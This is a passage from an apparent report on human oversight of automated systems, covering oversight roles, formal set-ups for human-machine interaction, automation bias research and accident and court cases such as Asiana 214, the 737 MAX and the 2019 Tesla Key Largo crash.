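What counts as evidence that oversight works depends on what the overseer is supposed to achieve. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguished nine jobs that a person in the loop may have. The table applies them to the nurse.

| Role | What the nurse is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong doses |
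| Resilience | Stop the pump or take over in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a dose |
| Dignitary | Make sure the patient is not left to a machine |
| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Show that a human was involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human |
| Interface | Help the patient deal with the pump |

These roles need different working conditions. To correct doses, the nurse needs time, training and a good display, but she can take the blame without any of them. A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" lets a hospital give her the accountability role while telling patients that she is there to correct errors. Other roles conflict directly, since a nurse who slows every decision down is a poor safeguard when a patient suddenly needs less of the drug.

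Crootof and her co-authors also warn lawmakers against adding a person just because a machine lacks some human ability. The combination may not have the strengths of both, and it has problems of its own, such as a nurse who stops checking because the software is usually right. They want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, starting with a clear statement of the person's job.

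### Three set-ups

Chiodo and colleagues wanted definitions strict enough that a company could not pass off a token overseer as a real one. They took these from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve by following steps. In that theory, a machine may consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers that the machine cannot compute itself. Here the oracle is the human overseer, who may be tired, inconsistent or wrong despite the name.

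Let x be the information the machine starts with, T the machine's procedure and f the person's way of answering questions. In simplified form, the three set-ups are:

- trivial monitoring: output = T(x), or nothing if the person stops the machine
- endpoint action: output = f(T(x))
- involved interaction: output = T(x, a₁, a₂, …), where each a is the person's answer to a question that may depend on her earlier answers

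Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner offers one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when, then what the driver needs to bring, then whether anyone else is coming, and calculates between questions. It might then recommend a train, or a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

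Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop does not determine which of these categories applies. A nurse who can only accept a proposed dose or stop the pump is doing trivial monitoring, even though each dose requires her approval. If she can type in a different rate, she has an endpoint action.

### What makes a query real

A company could make its software ask the nurse dozens of questions and ignore the answers. Chiodo and colleagues therefore count only "real" queries. A query is real if the person's answer can send the calculation down different paths and those paths do not all have the same set of possible results. Stopping the machine does not count as a result. If the pump asks whether the patient is in pain and then proposes 3 millilitres an hour whatever the nurse answers, the query is not real.

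Whether a query is real can depend on the other queries. Suppose a machine is trying to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. It first asks whether m is even. This is not a real query, because n could still be any whole number. It then asks whether k is even. This query is real, because the two answers together determine whether n is even. Without the question about m, the question about k would not be real either.

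The definition excludes software that ignores the nurse's answers, but Chiodo and colleagues admit that software could still meet it by asking her "What is 1+1?" and making the dose depend on her reply, or by doing the opposite of what she asks. An inspector would also have to analyse the program, because watching a nurse answer questions does not reveal how the software uses her answers.

The scheme also doesn't account for the fact that people, unlike oracles, can consider only a limited number of options. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, is mathematically almost the same as making a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options (just over a million), but a driver can answer twenty questions and can't read a million routes.

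A person can also turn one set-up into another by habit, which is how Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case. The banks could have weighed the credit score against other evidence, which would have been an endpoint action, but they simply applied it, which reduced their role to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues think SCHUFA could have prevented this with software that asked bank staff questions along the way, such as whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. That might help at first, but staff could come to answer the questions by habit too.

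### Five classes of failure

One member of Chiodo's team had advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. The developers understood technical faults well, but several said that other problems were "human error" and therefore not their responsibility. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some companies assign blame to human operators before they have sold anything. The team responded by dividing failures into five classes, so that failures other than software faults would not all be labelled "human error".

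They apply the classes to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where a detection system alerted an employee who had to arrange a check before anyone called the fire brigade.

| Where the failure lies | Typical examples | At Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Biased or wrong output | None identified, as the system detected the fire |
| The process and workflow | Too little time, power or support | The employee was on his third day and unsupervised, and a guard needed six minutes to climb to the attic |
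| The interface between person and machine | Incomplete output, poor training | The message was "fire", without an exact location, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building |
| The person | Tiredness, too much trust in the machine, lack of courage | The employee phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or expectations | French alarms never alert the fire brigade automatically |

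More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Investigators looking only for a technical fault or a human mistake would have found the employee's phone call and might have stopped there. Even this analysis classifies the call as "lacking courage", which is a harsh judgment on a man in his first week who could not reach his manager.

### Easier to explain but harder to blame?

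Chiodo and colleagues generally prefer involved interaction, partly because they think it makes decisions easier to explain. Each real query shows people part of what the software is working on and helps break one large opaque calculation into a chain of smaller ones. In what they call an "unavoidable" trade-off, responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because a longer chain contains more answers and calculations that might have caused a harm.

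Suppose the pump asks the nurse twelve questions during the night, about the patient's pain, his cough and whether comfort matters more than alertness. At four in the morning, an overdose slows his breathing. The log contains every question and answer, but her third answer influenced the fourth question, which may have changed how she saw the patient. It could be very hard to tell whether one of her answers led to the overdose.

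This difficulty is real, but the trade-off is less strict than Chiodo and colleagues claim. The log records that the software asked about the cough but doesn't record how the answer changed the dose, so more questions do not guarantee a better explanation. A designer can also provide more explanation without adding questions, for example by displaying the reading that led to each proposal. The decision would then be clearer to the nurse, who would still make only one choice.

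Investigators can sometimes also work out which of the nurse's answers affected the dose in a long exchange. If the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the software, investigators can rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the dose changes. This works less well if the new answer leads to questions the nurse never faced, because they would have to guess her answers.

The simple set-ups also make blame easy to assign, but not necessarily accurate. A log of the nurse pressing "accept" identifies her, but it isn't evidence that she could have known better. If easy attribution means blaming whoever pressed the button, it may be better to lose it.

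The law also does not always need to find the decisive cause. Chiodo and colleagues describe British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not determine whose asbestos caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and sometimes divided the compensation by length of exposure. Parliament later let victims claim the full amount from one employer, which could then recover shares from the others. A court could hold a hospital liable for understaffing and a manufacturer liable for a bad display without deciding which of the nurse's answers mattered most.

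The claim is a valid warning about long exchanges, especially badly recorded ones. It concerns causal responsibility more than duties or compensation. Chiodo and colleagues argue for it informally, and their mathematics does not prove the trade-off is unavoidable.

### Is a bare power to stop worth having?

Chiodo and colleagues, citing Crootof and her co-authors, call trivial monitoring a crucial safety role, though critics can make it sound pointless. Stopping a machine requires less skill than correcting it. A nurse who can't calculate the right dose may still see that the patient is turning blue, and could save his life by pressing "stop".

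The value of being able to stop a machine depends on what happens after it stops. Stopping a painkiller pump leaves the patient in pain, which is usually better than an overdose. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 switched itself off, the two junior pilots had to fly the airliner through a storm without reliable airspeed readings. The person also has to notice the danger in time, and experiments on attention can test whether people do.

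Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can be effective if the overseer understands the system well enough, has the self-control to act on their own judgment, has the power to intervene effectively, and has intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The pilots of flight 447 met the last two conditions, since they wanted to save the plane and could lower its nose. But they did not understand what was happening, and the alarms and probably panic made it hard for them to act on any judgment they formed.

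Designers can act on these conditions. A hospital can improve understanding with training and a better display, and self-control with shorter shifts and fewer interruptions. It can support good intentions by not penalising nurses who delay treatment to check a dose. Chiodo and colleagues object that such conditions are rather abstract and don't distinguish between set-ups. Listing the conditions also doesn't show that an ordinary hospital can meet all four on a night shift. Green's proposal would complement them well, because the hospital would have to prove that its nurses meet the conditions before relying on those nurses.

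### When fewer choices make people safer

Some ways of making oversight safer take control away from the overseer. If a drone is about to crash, software can block the most dangerous responses so that a distracted operator can't choose them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call this a dilemma because the restriction also weakens the link between the operator's choice and the outcome, which reduces the operator's moral responsibility.

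They tested its effect on 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, simulated AI support left six, four, two or one of the actions available, but it never removed the right one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating how responsible they felt.

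People with one available action chose correctly more often and faster than the other groups. They also felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less like the cause of the crash. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or felt responsibility among the groups with two, four and six actions.

The accuracy result is less impressive than it sounds because the software had removed every wrong action for the one-action group. These participants could fail only by rejecting the right action or running out of time. Real software would sometimes block the right action. The participants were also not trained overseers, and nobody could get hurt.

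The ratings measure only how responsible people felt. Those with a single option may have judged their position correctly, since they could only approve the software's choice or do nothing. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, they were doing trivial monitoring. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than one in fifty decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

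Faas and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that participants with two or four actions felt as responsible as those with all six. Designers may therefore be able to remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible. But removing them did not measurably improve accuracy until participants had no real choice left, so the compromise brought no safety benefit in this experiment. It could also tempt companies to add a second option that nobody would sensibly choose. Sterz and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them is neither effective nor a basis for moral responsibility.

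Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when a system is safest without meaningful human choice. A hospital with a drug pump like this might still keep a nurse nearby to stop it in an emergency. The hospital should then make someone else responsible for the routine doses, and tell the nurse so before her shift starts.

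## Can a supervising person notice a fault and act in time?

Even a nurse whose only job is to stop the pump in an emergency has to notice the emergency. She then has to work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it before the patient comes to harm. Supervision works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available

where the time available runs from the first sign of the fault to the last moment at which her action would still help. If an overdose becomes dangerous in ten minutes and she looks in every fifteen, she may miss it however fast she can press "stop".

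Several things can reduce the time a supervisor has to notice a fault and act. She may be wrong about which mode the system is in, or may not know that the function causing the problem exists. She may get no warning because the machine has not detected its own failure, which engineers call a silent failure. Years of reliable automation may also have weakened her skills and attention.

### The ironies of automation

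The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affects operators' skill and attention in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the operator is out of practice when it's needed. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

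Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this question in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed and had a poorer understanding of the situation. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving the answer instead of working it out themselves.

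The National Academies committee describes a "lumberjack effect" in later research, in which more automation improves results while everything works but can make them worse when something fails. People also spend the time that automation saves on other tasks, which is often why their employer bought the automation. For example, a nurse whose pump makes one mistake a month will reasonably spend most of her time with patients who need her more.

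### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a third pilot was observing. The following sequence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) and the board's slides, *Operational Factors*.

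1. The plane was too high. The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster, but the plane was below the target altitude he had set in case they had to abandon the landing. The autopilot therefore began to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into "hold", a mode in which it does not control speed.
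3. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed. The instructor was probably busy with the flaps.
4. The pilots switched their flight directors, which display steering guidance, off and on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed, but one was always on.
5. At 500 feet the speed had fallen to the correct 137 knots, and it continued to fall because the engines were still idling.
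6. At 90 feet and 110 knots, the instructor called "speed" and added power. The plane could no longer climb away.

Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot had believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he moved the levers, and that it would in any case "wake up" before the plane became too slow. The autothrottle did have a wake-up feature, but it did not work in hold mode.

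Other people had misunderstood the feature too. FlightGlobal reported from the board's hearing that the ground instructor who taught the pilot had three times seen the autothrottle fail to hold speed and still did not understand why. A test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had not understood it when he flew a Boeing 787 with a similar system. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that designers trying to compensate for human unreliability had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types", according to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014).

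The pilots' displays showed the airspeed throughout, but *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice it was too low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. Investigators told Rosenkrans that people's expectations direct where they look, so pilots who believe a machine is controlling the speed will check it less often. The pilots were also tired and busy. When they did see the danger, each thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. They had the information and, at first, enough time to act, but they lost most of that time because they were wrong about which mode was active.

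### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. If either of two sensors indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the high reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

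Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS when Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, the left sensor was reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. After the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

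A different crew had survived the same fault on the plane's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. However, he did not pass on everything the next crew needed. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, Indonesia's investigators listed among the causes that the maintenance log did not mention the continuous shaking or the checklist the crew had used. The night nurse had a similar problem when nobody told her about the pump's new setting.

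After the accident, the FAA told pilots what a faulty sensor could do and instructed them to leave the switches in the cutout position. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. Knowing which switches to use was not enough, because by then the plane was badly unbalanced and they also had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. MCAS then acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

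Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the shaking column and conflicting instruments that a bad sensor would also cause. The NTSB found that Boeing had not examined how these alerts together would affect pilots. Boeing had also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

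Unlike the pilots on the Asiana flight, who had too little warning, those on the MAX flights had too many warnings, none of which identified the cause. The NTSB compared the MAX crews' difficulty with that of the crew of Air France flight 447. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers test their assumptions with every alert a fault could produce, and that cockpits show pilots which action matters most.

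### How long does a driver need?

At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a car travels 90 metres in three seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres a second every second, the car needs another 64 metres to stop:

distance = vt + v²/2a = 30 × 3 + 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 90 + 64 = 154 metres

where v is the speed, t the time before braking and a the deceleration.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the warning, or from the event itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

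| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Effect on distance at 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds longer | 41 metres more |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer | 40 metres more |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer | 36 metres more |
| Any warning, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter | 17 metres less |
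| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 seconds shorter | 30 metres less |
| Warning with sound, compared with a visual warning only* | 1.41 seconds shorter | 42 metres less |

(* Five or fewer studies.)

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. The highest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that ten seconds is about enough.

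These figures probably underestimate how long ordinary drivers take. Almost all the studies used simulators, with only five taking place in a real car, and participants often expected something to happen. The figures are also averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can take much longer, and that the unusually slow drivers are the ones who crash. The figures also don't include all the time a driver needs, because someone can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

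Another review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and found that alerts shortened takeover times by about 65%, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues reported. Displays projected in the driver's line of sight shortened them by about 15%. Takeovers were faster in heavier traffic in these studies, but Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about half a second longer when there was traffic. Both reviews found that alerts shorten takeover times, which suggests that drivers will take over more slowly after silent failures, which come with no alert.

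### Checking a machine's advice

Doctors and loan officers usually have more than three seconds, but time alone does not make people check well. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow advice that other evidence contradicts. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students with a usually reliable computer aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events.

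Experts are better at catching a system's errors, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

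*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

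A conscientious checker can make results worse. Suppose the pump's software proposes the right dose 950 times out of 1,000. The nurse corrects 30 of the 50 wrong proposals, but also replaces 4% of the right ones, or 38, with wrong doses. The number of correct doses falls from 950 to 942. If the software improves to 990 right proposals and the nurse's rates stay the same, she corrects 6 wrong proposals and replaces about 40 right ones with wrong doses. To be useful, she now has to be much more selective about when she overrules the software.

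The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's AI systems. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested newer technology in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a course that included how to judge AI output critically. One group could consult correct chatbot advice on six written cases. For the other group, the researchers had put errors in the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The trial was small and used written cases, and because it had no group without AI, it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does suggest that a course does not reliably protect doctors from confident but wrong advice.

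Skills may also fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Bainbridge would have predicted this fall, but the study was not a randomised trial, and changes in patients or workload may explain some of it.

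The strongest encouraging evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. Between screening rounds, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary screening group, so screening with AI missed no more cancers than usual and perhaps fewer. An earlier analysis found that the AI group required 44% fewer readings.

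MASAI tested the whole arrangement and did not separately measure how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. Conditions for catching them were favourable, though, because the radiologists could examine the original image as well as the software's assessment, and nothing irreversible happened while they were looking.

### Remedies and their limits

Car makers increasingly use cameras to check whether drivers are watching the road. The cameras can detect a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone, but not whether the driver understands what is ahead. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one people, whom a camera would have classed as attentive, were looking at the obstacle but still hit it, apparently because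 they expected the car to avoid it.

Many monitoring systems do not achieve even that. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and judged one "acceptable", two "marginal" and eleven "poor".

Clearer displays help if someone looks at them. The Asiana plane highlighted the autothrottle's new mode for ten seconds while the pilots were busy with other things. A sound would have been harder to miss, but the MAX crews' experience suggests that not every change should have one. The NTSB wanted an alert suited to the situation. The 777 already had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising, not for landing, when a plane has less height to lose and the engines need time to respond.

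Training helps when it includes the failure itself. Drivers, for example, took back control a second faster the second time they had to. The NTSB thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, the Asiana pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The airline's policy of using as much automation as possible discouraged that practice. But Rosenkrans reports that the investigators thought overreliance on automation was hard to remove through practice and training.

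Another remedy is to keep the person doing some of the work. Studies that the National Academies committee reviewed found that periods of manual control made people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. The drivers in the Delft simulator also reacted faster when they shared the steering than when they traded it. A hospital could have doctors do colonoscopies without AI on some days. Patients on those days would lose whatever benefit the AI provides, so the case for periods of manual work is strongest where a failure would leave people to manage alone.

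### Which tasks leave enough time, and how to find out

A person is most likely to supervise well when a fault develops over minutes or longer, when she has evidence that does not come from the machine, and when stopping is safe. A radiologist reading a screening image has all three. So does a bedside nurse who can count breaths, provided she visits often enough. A nurse in a control room lacks independent evidence, and a loan officer with two hundred applications a day may have evidence but no time to read it. A driver at motorway speed whose car fails without alerting her usually has only seconds to act, and an abrupt stop can itself cause a crash. For such tasks, the machine has to detect its own failures and reach a safe state without help.

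A hospital could test whether supervision works for a particular system by planting faults and seeing who catches them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of fictitious weapons into their X-ray pictures. The hospital would test its regular nurses on ordinary shifts, with the usual number of patients, and would not tell them when to expect a fault. A hidden safeguard would keep the wrong doses from reaching anyone. The faults should include some that trigger no alarm and some that set off several at once.

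For each fault, the hospital would compare the time until the nurse corrected it with the time until the patient would have been harmed. The slowest responses matter more than the average. The hospital would also count how often nurses overruled correct doses, and check whether the nurses and the pump together did better than the pump alone.

A small trial can't prove much about rare mistakes. Even if nurses caught all 60 planted faults, the hospital couldn't rule out that they miss one in twenty, because nurses with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hospital would also need to repeat the trial after the nurses had used the pump for several months, because by then they might have started to trust it.

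## Does blame follow the control a person really had?

When a supervisor misses a fault, other people may blame her according to how much control she really had, or they may blame whoever was closest to the controls. Court cases and experiments offer some evidence about which they do. One of the fullest court records concerns a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019.

### The crash at Key Largo

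George McGee was driving about 100 miles home from his office in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It was a level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver throughout. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo, who was with her, was seriously injured.

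Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, set out what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed. On that kind of road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles an hour. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, which overrode the limit. Autopilot stayed on because he never pushed the pedal more than a fifth of the way down, so several modes of control were active at once.

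| Function | Who or what was performing it as the car neared the junction |
|---|---|
| Steering | Autopilot, until it shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. McGee also had a hand on the wheel |
| Choosing the speed | McGee, through the accelerator |
| Braking by the cruise control | Nothing, according to a notice that appeared on the dashboard 66 seconds before the crash. The two sides disputed how much of the cruise control was still working |
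| Emergency braking and collision warning | Neither came on. The two sides disputed whether the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking |
| Watching for stop signs and obstacles | McGee, who was looking at the floor |

The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it made no sound and did not brake. When Autopilot shut itself off, a visual alert appeared with no reason given. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe.

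McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds at his speed, if he had been watching. A driver who took three seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 140 metres to stop. So McGee had the time and skill to prevent the crash, but he wasn't paying attention. The lawsuit was largely about whether Tesla shared responsibility for his inattention.

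### What each side said about control

Tesla maintained that McGee had been in control and had used that control badly. Fortune (2025) reported that, as the trial opened, Tesla said the crash had "nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed a distracted driver. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was driving the car himself in the final moments, since his foot was on the accelerator and the car had sensed his hands on the wheel for at least 20 seconds. It also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

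The plaintiffs could accept all of this because they argued that Tesla had exercised control earlier, when it designed the car. They criticised three of Tesla's decisions.

Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane country road where McGee crashed. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, used maps to limit where the system could be used. The Cadillac's system was designed for hands-free driving, which Tesla considered a different kind of product.

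The plaintiffs also criticized how Autopilot monitored drivers' attention. It relied on sensing hands on the wheel, and after repeated warnings it locked the driver out, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's records showed all this, but the company did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the feature. Tesla responded that only four cars at the time used a camera to monitor drivers, and that no such feature would have restrained someone as reckless as McGee.

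The third complaint was that the car had detected the Tahoe and done nothing. Tesla explained that the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Tesla had designed the emergency braking, as was normal in the industry, to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because a car that braked for everything it detected beside the road would often brake unnecessarily.

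McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he knew it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign. But he also said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He had believed the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. These statements are compatible, because a person can know his legal duty and still expect the machine to catch his mistakes. If pressing the accelerator had switched off some of the braking he was counting on, he was also experiencing mode confusion.

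The plaintiffs' case was weakest on whether a better design would have changed the outcome. Drivers had dropped phones and run that same stop sign before Autopilot existed. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, the engineer who has argued for "meaningful human certification", conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have used his phone there without Autopilot. Judge Bloom let the case go ahead anyway. Under Florida law, a harm can have several legal causes, as long as each was a substantial factor. The plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other possibility before a jury could hear the case.

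### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the Expert Institute, and Tesla owed its share of the total:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee owed nothing under the verdict because he had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant.

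More than four-fifths of the money is therefore punitive damages, which Tesla's 33% share of the fault did not reduce. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but the size of the punitive award makes it seem to have been angrier with the company. The jurors' percentages divide fault, so they don't measure influence as Douer and Meyer's human share does.

Who was suing mattered a great deal. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most American states, a driver whom a jury found 67% at fault would collect nothing. The same division of blame can therefore leave a manufacturer owing a large sum or nothing, depending on who sues. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla.

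Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Tesla Must Pay $243 Milllion In 2019 Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside groups have joined in. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to punish, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

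An association of plaintiffs' lawyers counters that such verdicts encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, again arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026).

The punitive award looks more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Tesla says that Florida requires "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" for punitive damages, and that a state appeals court rejected them in 2025 on nearly identical evidence about Autopilot. If the court removes only the punitive award, Tesla will still owe compensatory damages, even though the driver was looking at the floor when the car crashed.

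### The Uber crash in Tempe

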